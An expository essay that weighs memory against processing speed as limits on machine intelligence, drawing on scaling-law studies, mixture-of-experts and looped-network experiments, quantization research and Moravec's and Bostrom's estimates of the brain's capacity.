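A driver who sees a child run into the road has about a second and a half to brake. A machine that thinks like the driver but a million times more slowly would take seventeen days to reach the same decision. Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, uses a similar pair of machines to argue that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. Both run the same program and compute the same function, but only the fast one can guide a body through the world. He compares the slow one to missile-defence software that would otherwise work perfectly but runs a thousand times too slowly to intercept anything.

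Billy Brown argued on the Extropians list in 2000 that an AI would stop being useful, even as a research tool, once it ran more than a hundred to a thousand times slower than a person. By that standard, a shortage of fast memory is often tolerable. Llama 3 70B takes 20 seconds per token when it reads its parameters from a solid-state drive, which is only about seventy times slower than a person speaks.

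An AI with too little processing power can also lose to faster competitors. Rogers conceded in 2001 that an AI could grow very slowly over the Internet, but he expected an AI on better hardware to overtake it, probably without anyone ever noticing the slower one.

The best reply is that a deadline is part of the task and doesn't determine what a mind can think. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued in 1989 that extreme slowness doesn't violate any necessary condition for thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that meeting aliens who thought a thousand times faster than people would not show that people fail to understand their own languages. Dennett himself accepts part of this. He writes that a mind could run a hundred times more slowly and lose nothing if everything important in the world slowed down by the same factor.

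Maudlin's reply defends premise 3, which is only about whether the machine can have the thought. But if intelligence includes driving a car or holding a conversation, the conclusion that memory alone limits a machine's intelligence is still open to objection. Even people who think memory matters most tend to require speed as well. Sokol (2026), for example, argues in *Intelligence Is a Memory Problem, Not a Computation Problem* that intelligence consists mainly of stored experience, but adds that a mind must find the relevant part "fast enough to matter".

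### Searches that outlast the universe

Some delays are so long that the task is practically impossible. Suppose a delivery driver wants the shortest round trip through 30 addresses. There are 29!/2 routes, or about 4.4 × 10^30. A program that checks them one at a time needs very little memory, only enough for the distances, the current route and the best one so far. But at a billion routes per second it would need 140 trillion years, about ten thousand times the age of the universe. A processor a million times faster would still need 140 million years.

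No computer could be fast enough to check every route between 60 addresses. Resch (2023), in *Limiting factor to the Intelligence Singularity?*, pointed the Extropians list to the physicist Seth Lloyd's work on how fast matter can compute, and argued that such limits imply a physical limit on intelligence. Lloyd calculated that one kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. Even if each operation checked a whole route, the search at that speed would take about 300 billion times the age of the universe.

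But the driver doesn't need to check every route. If two partial routes cover the same addresses and end at the same address, the longer one cannot be part of the shortest trip, so the program can forget it. In 1962 Richard Bellman, and independently Michael Held and Richard Karp, published a method based on this idea. For 30 addresses it takes about 110 billion steps, or two minutes at a billion steps per second, but the program has to store up to 7.8 billion partial distances, which take 31 GB at four bytes each. Later programs also avoid using most of this memory by ruling out large groups of routes early. In 2006 one of them found the shortest tour through 85,900 points and proved that no shorter one exists. A huge number of possible solutions is therefore poor evidence that a problem takes a huge amount of time.

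For some problems, there is provably no such shortcut. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed in 1981 that the time needed to work out who can win a chess position grows exponentially with the size of the board in the worst case, whatever method is used. A machine could solve a large case of this kind in principle, but it will never finish in practice. If that counts as impossible, the same standard should apply to memory, since a machine that depends on Williams's way of saving memory will not finish a long computation either.

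### The computation that produces a model

The Chinese Room thought experiment assumes that the rule book already exists, but nobody writes a language model's parameters by hand. A long computation produces them, and until some machine has completed it, there is no capable model to run at any speed.

Of the six or so operations per parameter that training takes for each token, two, a multiplication and an addition, produce the prediction, just as when the model is in use. The computer then works backward through the network. It spends two more operations per parameter on passing the error back to the previous layer, and another two on calculating how the parameter should change. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, so the total was

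6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations,

as much arithmetic as the finished model does in writing 45 trillion tokens. One H100 would need 200 years for this at its peak speed. ASCI White, the fastest supercomputer of 2001, would have needed about 28,000 years. Storage would have been a much smaller obstacle. At the disk prices of the time, the 1.1 TB that training needs would have cost less than $4,000, and the training text, at about four bytes per token, another $200,000. So although an ordinary computer of 2001 could have run the model slowly, no computer of that year could have produced it.

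A formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the company DeepMind published in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) shows how a shortage of training affects a model. They trained more than 400 networks of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the results with

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L is the *loss*, the natural logarithm of the model's perplexity on new text, so a lower L means better predictions. The constant 1.69 stands for the unpredictability of the text itself. The next term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the last is the penalty for too little training text.

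Chinchilla, the model DeepMind built on the basis of this work, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.94, or a perplexity of about 7. If a machine had to stop after a ten-thousandth of that computation, about 16 hours' work for one H100, the best loss it could achieve would be 2.68, or a perplexity of about 15, with half a billion parameters and 19 billion tokens. More memory would not help, because training a larger network would leave time for less text, and the loss would rise. A shortage of parameters sets a similar floor. By the formula, a network with 700 million parameters never gets below a loss of 2.09, however long it trains, though this last figure is only a rough guide because it is extrapolated far beyond the experiments.

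In the formula, adding parameters or training text reduces the loss, but adding either also increases the number of operations needed for training. The formula therefore does not support Sokol's claim that such scaling laws confirm his view and that raw processing power matters far less than the number of stored associations.

Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), reconstructed much of the original data from a published graph and found that the formula fitted it poorly. Their own fit has exponents of 0.35 and 0.37 and a constant of 1.82, which changes the 2.68 above to about 2.63. Developers have also moved away from the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. Llama 3 70B was trained on more than 200, because a smaller network with extra training takes less computation to run. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language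 Models* (2024), estimated that better methods had halved the operations needed for a given loss about every eight months since 2012. If Hall is right about efficiency, this halving can't continue forever.

The best reply to the training objection is that training has to happen only once. Mike Linksvayer made this point on the Extropians list in 2000, after a talk by John Koza, who pioneered evolving programs by copying and altering the most successful ones. Koza had found that learning a tiny piece of human ability took about 10^15 operations. Linksvayer replied that anyone can copy a program once it has learned something, so the amount of computation needed to learn it is mostly irrelevant. Brown answered that just running a humanlike mind might take 10^15 operations per second, and that evolving one would probably take years on a machine a hundred to ten thousand times faster.

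Linksvayer is right about any machine that receives a finished model. A slow machine could also train the model itself and end up with the same parameters thousands of years later. But someone has to train the model before anyone can copy it, and if nobody can train it fast enough, it will not exist when people need it.

### More time for a finished model

Could a model weakened by limited training make up for it by thinking longer? Vernor Vinge doubted in 1993 that speed could make up for a weaker mind. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of doggy living would "add up to any human insight". Language models allow a more modest version of his experiment, because they can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and researchers can vary how much they write.

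Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, in *s1* (2025), tested a model with 32 billion parameters on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. Whenever the model produced the signal to stop reasoning, their system replaced it with the word "Wait". This raised the model's score on the 2024 problems from 15 out of 30 to 17. The score stopped rising after about six such interruptions, and too many could send the model into repetitive loops.

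Models that have learned to reason at length can gain much more. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 with three settings for how long it reasons. OpenAI reported that the model, without outside tools, scored about 50% on the 2025 AIME problems at the lowest setting, 80% at the middle one and 92% at the highest. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that depends more on recalling facts, the score rose only from 86% to 90%, though it also had less room to rise.

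Each further gain in accuracy tends to take more computation than the last. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes accuracy as rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens, until the returns drop sharply. Before that drop, each doubling of the tokens adds about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds five points, going from 50% to 90% takes eight doublings, or 256 times as many tokens. The guide also cites a 2024 study by Charlie Snell and colleagues for the claim that a smaller model with more reasoning can match a larger one, but the study's finding was narrower. Extra computation let a small model beat one 14 times larger on problems that the small model already solved some of the time. It helped little on the hardest problems, where a larger model was the better use of computation.

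Some problems do need a very long run. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) tests a method called Delethink, in which a model reasons in chunks and the system clears its context after each one, keeping only the question and the end of the latest reasoning. The KV cache therefore stays small however long the model thinks. The researchers sampled 128 answers to each of the 30 AIME problems from 2025, allowing up to 128,000 tokens of reasoning. With very long reasoning, the model reliably solved several problems that it rarely solved with short reasoning, but others did not improve. A model that reasoned without clearing its context stopped sooner and levelled off at lower accuracy. For the problems that improved, the model needed more time but no extra memory.

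Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that accuracy rises with the length of reasoning at first, then falls as the output becomes repetitive. It suggests that accuracy may fall because the model revises its own work more times. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracks when a model changes its answer, and links long reasoning to models abandoning correct answers. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) studies models that keep reasoning after they have found the solution. Generating 8,000 tokens costs 16 times as much as generating 500, so the operator may pay more for a worse result. Some of the evidence for this decline compares long answers with short ones, and a model tends to write more when it is struggling, so the difficulty of the problem may explain both the length and the errors. The loops in the *s1* experiment are better evidence, because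 the researchers lengthened the reasoning themselves.

None of this contradicts premise 3, which compares the same program on fast and slow hardware, but it does weaken a broader belief that often goes with it, that a weak machine can eventually think anything if it has enough time. A fixed model often reaches a point where more time doesn't improve its results, and its developers then have to train it further or make it larger.

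### Two shortages with the same effect

Two machines can each take 20 seconds per token to run Llama 3 70B for one user, but for different reasons. The H100 is slow because it reads the parameters from a solid-state drive. The other machine keeps all the parameters in local memory but does only 7 billion operations per second. A 500-token answer takes almost three hours on either machine, which is too slow for someone who needs it within an hour but acceptable to someone who can wait three. The user cannot tell from the delay whether the machine is short of local memory or processing power.

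Chess endgames show how far memory and processing power can replace each other. Tables that cover every position with up to seven pieces take up about 18 TB, and a program that has them can play these endings perfectly by looking up each move. In some positions the winning side needs more than 500 moves to force checkmate, too many for a program to find by trying every continuation. A machine without room for the tables may never find the win in practice. But calculating the first complete set, in 2012, took months on a supercomputer in Moscow, and without fast processors it would not have existed, however much disk space was available. In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, van Emden and Vellino use this exchange between memory and calculation to ask which programs resemble human thinking. They draw on Donald Michie's idea of a "human window", a middle range between programs that store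 too much for a person to follow and programs that calculate too much.

The two resources still differ when there is no deadline. A slow processor with enough storage will eventually finish any finite computation, but a machine with too little storage for the directory of random telephone numbers will never be able to recite it, however fast its processor is.

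## Experiments that change memory and computation separately

According to premise 1, a mind can grasp more if it can hold a larger model of the world. Larger language models usually do better, which seems to support the premise, but the improvement could come from either more memory or more processing. An ordinary network uses every parameter for every token, so one with ten times the parameters also does ten times the arithmetic. Some newer networks store more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token, or do more arithmetic with the same parameters, so they test the premise more directly.

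### More parameters with the same arithmetic

In a mixture of experts, most layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. So a developer can add experts while leaving the arithmetic per token almost unchanged.

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a study from Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares four networks trained on the same 262 billion tokens. Each network used 3.8 billion parameters per token, but the total stored ranged from 4.1 billion to 39.5 billion. The scores below are percentages on TriviaQA (quiz questions), BBH (difficult reasoning puzzles), GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition math problems).

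| Network | Parameters stored | TriviaQA | MMLU | BBH | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.1 billion | 33.0 | 48.6 | 42.8 | 35.5 | 15.2 |
| Mixture of experts | 26.7 billion | 48.8 | 57.4 | 50.9 | 58.4 | 28.3 |
| Fewer experts, plus a lookup table | 26.7 billion | 50.7 | 60.4 | 55.9 | 60.6 | 30.7 |
| The same experts, larger table | 39.5 billion | 51.8 | 60.6 | 57.5 | 62.6 | 30.6 |

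The first two rows are the cleanest comparison. With 6.5 times as many parameters and the same arithmetic per token, every score rose substantially, which is good evidence for premise 1. Accuracy rose by 16 percentage points on the quiz questions and 23 points on the word problems, so the gain extended beyond recalling facts. Differences of a point or two between the lower rows could be due to chance.

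In the Apple study *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), Abnar, Shah and colleagues asked how to get the best network from a fixed amount of training computation. They varied the share of experts that the router leaves unused for each token from zero to 98%. Their largest training run took 10^21 operations, less than twelve days' work for one H100 at its peak speed. When they set no limit on the number of parameters, networks that left more experts unused reached a lower loss. But these networks also did less arithmetic per token, so the same budget covered more training text. Their advantage came from extra text as well as extra memory, and the budget did not include the memory or the communication between processors that they would need.

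When Abnar and colleagues fixed the total number of parameters, leaving more experts unused did not always help. Below about 500 million parameters, an ordinary network was usually best. Among networks with the same loss, those that did more arithmetic per token answered questions about a supplied passage better, while scores on general knowledge depended only on the loss. Abnar and colleagues suspect that the extra arithmetic explains the difference, but say this needs further analysis.

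### When memory is scarce

*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary network of 1.1 billion parameters with mixtures of two and four experts of the same total size, which use only some of their parameters for each token. All three were given the same training computation. The mixtures did 36% and 61% less arithmetic per token, so they could train on more text. Once the ordinary network had trained on more text than was ideal for its size, the mixtures reached a lower loss. All three networks had the same number of parameters, so memory capacity alone cannot explain the difference.

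Ludziejewski and colleagues used more than 280 training runs to derive a formula for the best number of experts. The table shows the formula's predictions for a machine that must hold both the parameters and a KV cache of 16,000 tokens. A model with one expert is an ordinary network.

| Training operations | 24 GB of memory | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
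| 10^22 | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10^23 | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10^24 | 1 | 1 | 16 |

A developer with 24 GB and 10^24 operations has so little memory that the network should use every parameter for every token. A little more memory would probably help this developer more than a little more computation. A developer with 640 GB and 10^21 operations has memory to spare but is short of computation. Which resource is the limit depends on how much of each the developer already has. The largest networks in the experiments had only 5 billion parameters, so the bottom rows are extrapolations.

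### Looking up phrases in a table

A network can also store extra parameters in a table and read a few entries for each token. In one design, the network compares its current state with a large set of learned keys and reads the values paired with the closest ones. These keys and values are parameters, so unlike the KV cache, they stay the same between conversations. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) reported that a 12-layer network with one such memory did better than an ordinary 24-layer network and ran twice as fast. *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024), from Meta, extended the method to millions of keys and found the largest gains on questions of fact.

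Cheng and colleagues simplified the lookup in a design they call Engram. A fixed formula turns the last two or three tokens, such as "Alexander the Great", into row numbers in a table. The network reads those rows and adds them to its own calculation. Two different phrases can land on the same row, and one phrase can mean different things in different texts, so the network multiplies what it reads by a number between 0 and 1 that it calculates from the context. A number near 0 makes it ignore the entry.

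Cheng and colleagues tested how much of a network's memory should go to such a table by moving parameters from the experts to the table, while keeping the total number of parameters and the arithmetic per token fixed. The best networks gave the table 20 to 25% of the parameters not used for a given token. In the larger of two series, with 9.9 billion parameters, this reduced the loss from 1.725 to 1.711. With 60% in the table, a network did about as well as one with no table, and beyond that it did worse. A table can therefore replace some of the experts but not all of them, because it cannot do their calculations.

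They also attached tables of different sizes to a network of 3 billion parameters. The loss kept falling as the table grew to about 13 billion parameters, although the arithmetic per token stayed the same.

In the 26.7-billion-parameter networks, replacing 17 of the 72 experts with a table of phrases raised the score on reasoning puzzles by 5 points, more than the 1.9-point gain on quiz questions. Part of the improvement in reasoning probably comes from computation that the table saves. An ordinary network spends several layers working out what a familiar phrase refers to. In an earlier study that Cheng and colleagues cite, a model reading "Diana, Princess of Wales" represented the last word as a country in its first layers, then as a title, and only in the sixth layer as a particular person. A table provides this information at once, which leaves more layers for other work. By one measure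 of similarity, the fifth layer of the network with a table resembled about the twelfth layer of the network without one.

When Cheng and colleagues switched off the table in a trained network, the network kept only 29 to 44% of its scores on factual tests, but 81 to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. The network had clearly come to store many of its facts in the table. But it was never trained without the table, so some of the loss may come from the sudden change.

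### Keeping the table in slower memory

Running Llama 3 70B from a solid-state drive makes it nearly 500 times slower, because the processor has to read every parameter for every token. A lookup table requires far less reading because each token uses only a few rows. The row numbers depend only on the text, so the machine can request those rows before the network uses them. A router picks experts based on the results of the layers before it, so the machine can't request the chosen experts until those layers have run.

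Cheng and colleagues tested this with a table of 100 billion parameters. Even at one byte per parameter, the table would not fit in the 80 GB of local memory on their processor, an Nvidia H800. They kept it in the computer's main memory and fetched the rows while the processor worked on the first layer. A network of 4 billion parameters slowed by 1.9%, from 9,032 tokens per second to 8,858, and one of 8 billion slowed by 2.8%. The test measured only speed. Because the main memory was in the same computer, the test does not show that a network could read such a table from a distant machine.

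DeepSeek has since released a model that uses this design. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model has 552 billion parameters in its main network and 196 billion in Engram tables, and uses 16 billion parameters for each token it writes. The tables take up 196 GB at one byte per parameter. During one stage of training, DeepSeek kept them in the processors' own memory, partly to avoid running out of main memory. DeepSeek also changed many other things in this model, so we can't tell from its test scores how much the tables contributed. Alibaba adopted a similar table, also because it adds capacity with very little extra arithmetic, according to *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026).

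### More arithmetic with the same parameters

A *looped* network sends its data through the same layers several times, so it does more arithmetic for each token without storing more parameters. Unlike in long written reasoning, the extra work happens inside the network before it produces the next token.

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) found that looped networks can match much deeper ordinary ones on reasoning tasks, and argued that loops can in theory substitute for written reasoning steps. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes a larger proof-of-concept model that reasoned much better when it repeated its layers more times.

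Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained two looped models, called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on up to 7.7 trillion tokens. The models go through their layers up to four times. On most tests they matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. On OlympiadBench, a collection of difficult science and mathematics problems, the larger Ouro model scored 76.4%, compared with 75.3% for Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters.

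Looping saved memory here but not arithmetic, since four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take about as many operations as one pass through 10.4 billion. Different developers trained the models on different data, so looping may not explain the whole result.

Zhu and colleagues also varied the number of passes in the finished 2.6-billion-parameter model. The MMLU scores come from the basic version and the OlympiadBench scores from a version with further training in reasoning.

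| Passes | MMLU | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.6 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 67.6 | 68.6 |
| 3 | 73.6 | 75.6 |
| 4 | 74.6 | 76.4 |
| 5 | 74.4 | 71.9 |
| 6 | 73.8 | 69.2 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 39.3 |

The network performed best with about the number of passes used in training, and further passes made it worse. On OlympiadBench, it scored about half as much with eight passes as with four. More computation therefore helps a network of fixed size only if the network has learned to use it. The low scores after one pass are a little misleading, because the network learned to spread its work over several passes. A network trained to finish in one pass would probably have done better.

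Many tokens do not need all four passes. Zhu and colleagues trained the model to estimate when another pass would no longer help. On MMLU, the smaller model reached 66% with an average of 2.5 passes, compared with about 67% with all four.

Looping can also take more memory than the number of parameters suggests, because each pass produces its own keys and values, so four passes need a KV cache four times as large. The model needs all four sets while it reads its input. While it writes its output, however, Zhu and colleagues found that keeping only the last pass's keys and values reduced its GSM8K score very little, from 78.9% to 78.85%. Keeping only those from the first pass reduced the score to 18.7%.

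### An arithmetic test for looped networks

To separate reasoning from knowledge, Zhu and colleagues trained small networks on a task that requires very few facts. Each network is given an expression such as (a × b) + c and must output the remainder when the result is divided by 23, without writing down any steps. Random guessing would be right about 4% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for expressions of three lengths.

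| Layers | Passes | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 6 | 1 | 84.7 | 59.5 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |

With one pass, a two-layer network could barely do the task. With six passes, it did as much computation as the 12-layer network and gave more correct answers, while storing only a sixth as many layers. This is strong evidence against premise 1 as a general rule, because the network with the smaller memory handled the longer problems better. However, the six-layer network with two passes did slightly worse than the 12-layer network on expressions of 10 operations and clearly worse on those of 16.

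Part of the advantage may come from training. An expression of this kind requires the same operation repeatedly. A looped network has to learn that operation only once, while the 12-layer network may have to learn it separately in several layers. Looping may help less on tasks without such repetition.

### How much one parameter can hold

Researchers measure a network's storage capacity by training it on random facts, which it cannot work out and has to memorize. Suppose a person's employer is chosen at random from 256 companies. This fact carries 8 bits, since 2^8 is 256. If the trained network gives the correct company a probability of one half, one bit of uncertainty remains, so the network has memorized 7 bits. The researchers add up the memorized bits for all the facts and divide by the number of parameters.

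Zhu and colleagues trained networks with 1 million to 40 million parameters on invented biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 people, repeating each biography 1,000 times. Each biography gave a name, gender, birth date, university, subject of study and employer. The networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, and using four passes through the layers did not change that amount. On this evidence, extra computation improves reasoning but does not let a network store more facts. However, the networks were very small, and nobody has repeated the comparison at the size of the Ouro models.

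The biographies come from earlier work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who also measured about 2 bits per parameter in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024). Networks trained on each fact only 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested a mixture of 32 experts that used less than 9% of its parameters for each token. It stored only about 1.3 times less knowledge per parameter than an ordinary network. The amount of knowledge therefore depended mainly on the network's total number of parameters, and very little on how many it used at once.

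John Morris and colleagues measured a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025). They trained networks on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the figure only from about 3.5 to 3.8, so the number of bits in a parameter is a poor guide to how much a network learns to store there.

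At 2 bits per parameter, Llama 3 70B would store 140 billion bits, or 17.5 GB, and at 3.6 bits it would store 31.5 GB. The lower figure is enough for about 4.2 billion random ten-digit telephone numbers, so the directory of a million numbers would take up well under a thousandth of it. The parameters themselves take up 140 GB and have enough possible states to store that much information. The measured ceiling comes from the way networks learn, so a better training method might raise it.

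The model's capacity is small compared with what it reads in training. If Chinchilla's estimated loss is a guide, even a good language model has roughly 2.8 bits of uncertainty per token. Llama's 15 trillion training tokens would then contain about 42 trillion bits that the model could not predict from general patterns, which is 300 times the lower estimate of its capacity and about 170 times the higher one. However long the finished model runs, it cannot recall most of these details unless it can look them up elsewhere.

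The network probably stores fewer facts than the estimated maximum, because most facts appear far fewer than 1,000 times in the training text and the same parameters have to hold grammar and skills. The estimate also assumes that measurements on small networks apply to one with 70 billion parameters.

### Storing parameters in fewer bits

If a parameter holds only 2 to 4 bits of knowledge, storing it in 16 bits seems wasteful. An engineer can round each parameter to one of a few values and multiply each group of neighbouring parameters by a shared number, called a scale. At 4 bits per parameter, Llama 3 70B takes 35 GB plus a little for the scales, and fits on a single H100.

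Tim Dettmers and Luke Zettlemoyer tested such rounding on models with up to 176 billion parameters in *The Case for 4-bit Precision* (2023). For a given total number of bits, a larger model at 4 bits per parameter was almost always best. At 3 bits, the damage from rounding usually outweighed the benefit of more parameters.

Rounding parameters does more damage to a network that is full of facts. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding to 8 bits per parameter preserved everything their networks had memorized, but rounding to 4 bits reduced the amount memorized from 2 bits per parameter to about 0.7. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues reported a related effect in *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024). The more text a network of a given size had trained on, the more its performance degraded when they rounded its parameters afterward. Llama 3 70B trained on more than 200 tokens per parameter, so it may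 lose more from rounding than the older models that Dettmers and Zettlemoyer tested.

A network can tolerate fewer bits per parameter if it trains with rounded parameters from the start. In *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024), Shuming Ma and colleagues restricted most parameters to −1, 0 or 1, which takes about 1.6 bits each. From 3 billion parameters upward, their models performed about as well as 16-bit models of the same size. But a parameter with only three possible values can't hold 2 bits of knowledge, so a 16-bit network should remember more if both kinds are filled with random facts. Their models were trained on only 100 billion tokens, and ordinary tests of ability may not reveal the difference.

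DeepSeek applies similar rounding to the KV cache. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, most stored numbers take 4 bits, and each group of 16 shares an 8-bit scale, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per number. DeepSeek reports only a marginal loss of performance. It keeps 8 bits per number for the most recent tokens, because rounding does more damage there.

### Whether facts need memory and reasoning needs computation

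These experiments suggest that memory limits knowledge and computation limits reasoning. In the tests on invented biographies and remainders, extra passes improved a network's arithmetic but did not let it memorize more. A mixture of experts also memorized nearly as much per parameter as a network that did far more computation. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) by Samy Jelassi and colleagues, which Abnar and colleagues cite, found that adding experts kept improving memorization, but reasoning levelled off and fell behind that of ordinary networks with the same total number of parameters.

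The division is less clear in ordinary tasks. In the networks that Cheng and colleagues trained, extra parameters raised scores on word problems at least as much as on quiz questions. A word problem requires knowledge of language and of the things the problem describes, and a network that can look up a phrase has more layers left for the calculation. Extra passes also raised Ouro's score on MMLU, which depends heavily on facts. The passes could not have added facts to the parameters, but they may have helped the model find and combine the ones it had.

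A network also needs computation to fill its memory. In the experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, doubling the amount stored per parameter took ten times the training. A developer without enough computation for that training will get a model that stores less knowledge, even with plenty of room for more parameters.

Premise 1 is therefore right about facts that a machine cannot work out or look up, because each one takes up space. For reasoning, the memory a network needs depends on how many facts and rules the problem draws on, and a longer chain of steps does not by itself require more parameters. Arithmetic with remainders after division by 23 needs very few parameters. Its complete multiplication table has 529 entries of about 4.5 bits each, so at 2 bits per parameter it would fit into some 1,200 parameters. A legal question may take no more steps but draw on thousands of statutes and cases.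 If the deciding statute or case is not stored in the parameters and the machine cannot look it up, extra passes through the layers will not supply it.

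## What the human brain suggests about memory and speed

Experiments on neural networks show how ability changes when a developer adds memory or computation, but not how much of each a mind with human abilities needs. The human brain, a working example of such a mind, has about 100 billion nerve cells, or *neurons*, which send each other brief electrical pulses called *spikes*. A spike passes from one neuron to the next at a junction called a *synapse*, and most neuroscientists think the brain stores much of what it learns by changing the strength of its synapses.

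Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in the early 1970s his laboratory's mainframe was far too weak for even simple stereo vision in real time. He concluded that matching the whole nervous system would take enormously more speed and memory. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI, thought that existing computers were good enough and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec set out to measure the gap between existing computers and the nervous system.

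### Moravec's megabyte for every MIPS

In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, Moravec (1998) estimates the brain's processing speed by scaling up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. A million fibres carry the retina's output to the brain, and each signals edges or movement in one small patch of the image about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect edges or movement in one patch. Processing a million patches ten times a second therefore takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimates its speed at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

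The estimate works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which is probably too few to simulate one. It is for efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does as a whole. It also assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much work for its size as the retina.

Moravec assumes that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses can store one byte, which gives 100 million megabytes, or 100 TB. The brain would then have one megabyte of memory for every MIPS of speed. He found about the same ratio in computers from the first electronic machines to the supercomputers of the 1990s. He calls memory divided by speed a *time constant*, which is roughly the time a computer takes to run through its memory once. At one megabyte per MIPS, the time constant is one second.

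His example is a series of Macintosh computers that all ran at half a MIPS.

| Model | Memory | Time constant | Moravec's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Macintosh (1984) | 1/8 MB | 0.25 seconds | very fast |
| "Fat Mac" | 1/2 MB | 1 second | larger programs at tolerable speed |
| Mac Plus | 1 MB | 2 seconds | almost slow |
| Mac Classic | 4 MB | 8 seconds | intolerably slow |

The extra memory let owners run larger programs, which took longer, but it did not slow the processor down. Moravec thinks customers keep the ratio steady by asking whether the next dollar would be better spent on speed or on memory, which is the test for a binding constraint. The ratio therefore depends on prices and on how long people are willing to wait. Moravec explains the match with the brain by saying that people build computers to respond at a human pace. A video processor has many MIPS for each megabyte,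 while an automatic data library has many megabytes for each MIPS. So the one-second rule describes machines that work alongside people and is not a law about intelligence.

### A hundred signals per second

In March 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom posted to the Extropians list the abstract of a paper in which Moravec estimated the speed and memory needed to match the brain (Bostrom (1998), in *ANNOUNCEMENT*). In his own paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) concluded that speed would be harder to obtain than memory.

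He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17 operations per second and treated as close to an upper bound. Like Moravec, he thought one byte per synapse was reasonable. Computers of the time had about one byte of memory for each operation per second, but a synapse with one byte would handle about a hundred signals per second. A computer simulating every neuron would therefore run short of speed before memory.

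The number of synapses does not affect this comparison, because memory and speed both grow in proportion to it. What remains is

time constant = bytes per synapse / (signals per second × operations per signal).

Bostrom's figures give a time constant of 1/(100 × 5), or 0.002 seconds (0.005 with his rounding). This result depends heavily on how often a synapse carries a signal, and his figure of 100 times per second now looks far too high as an average. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses a range of 0.1 to 2 times per second. At 0.1, Bostrom's other figures give a time constant of two seconds, close to Moravec's, so most of the disagreement between the two men comes from the assumed signal rate.

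Bostrom also considered the case where programs could imitate groups of neurons as efficiently as Moravec assumed. The speed requirement would then fall a thousandfold, to somewhat below the memory requirement. He added that such programs would probably need at least ten times less memory too, but gave no evidence for that figure.

### Messages between neurons

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, measures the brain's power by its internal communication, using traversed edges per second (TEPS), a unit from a supercomputer test. In the test, a machine follows the links of a huge random network, so it spends much of its time fetching data from scattered places in memory or from other processors. In the brain, each synapse counts as a link and each spike crossing it as a traversal. With 180 to 320 trillion synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, the brain makes 18 to 640 trillion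 traversals per second. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) compares this with 23 trillion for Sequoia, then the best supercomputer on the test. By this measure, the brain was between roughly equal to Sequoia and thirty times as powerful.

This estimate ignores communication inside neurons and assumes that synapses carry spikes as often as the average neuron fires. A neuron also has thousands of links, while a point in the test network has about 32. But random links are especially hard for a computer to follow, so the brain's network may be easier to follow if most of its links are short.

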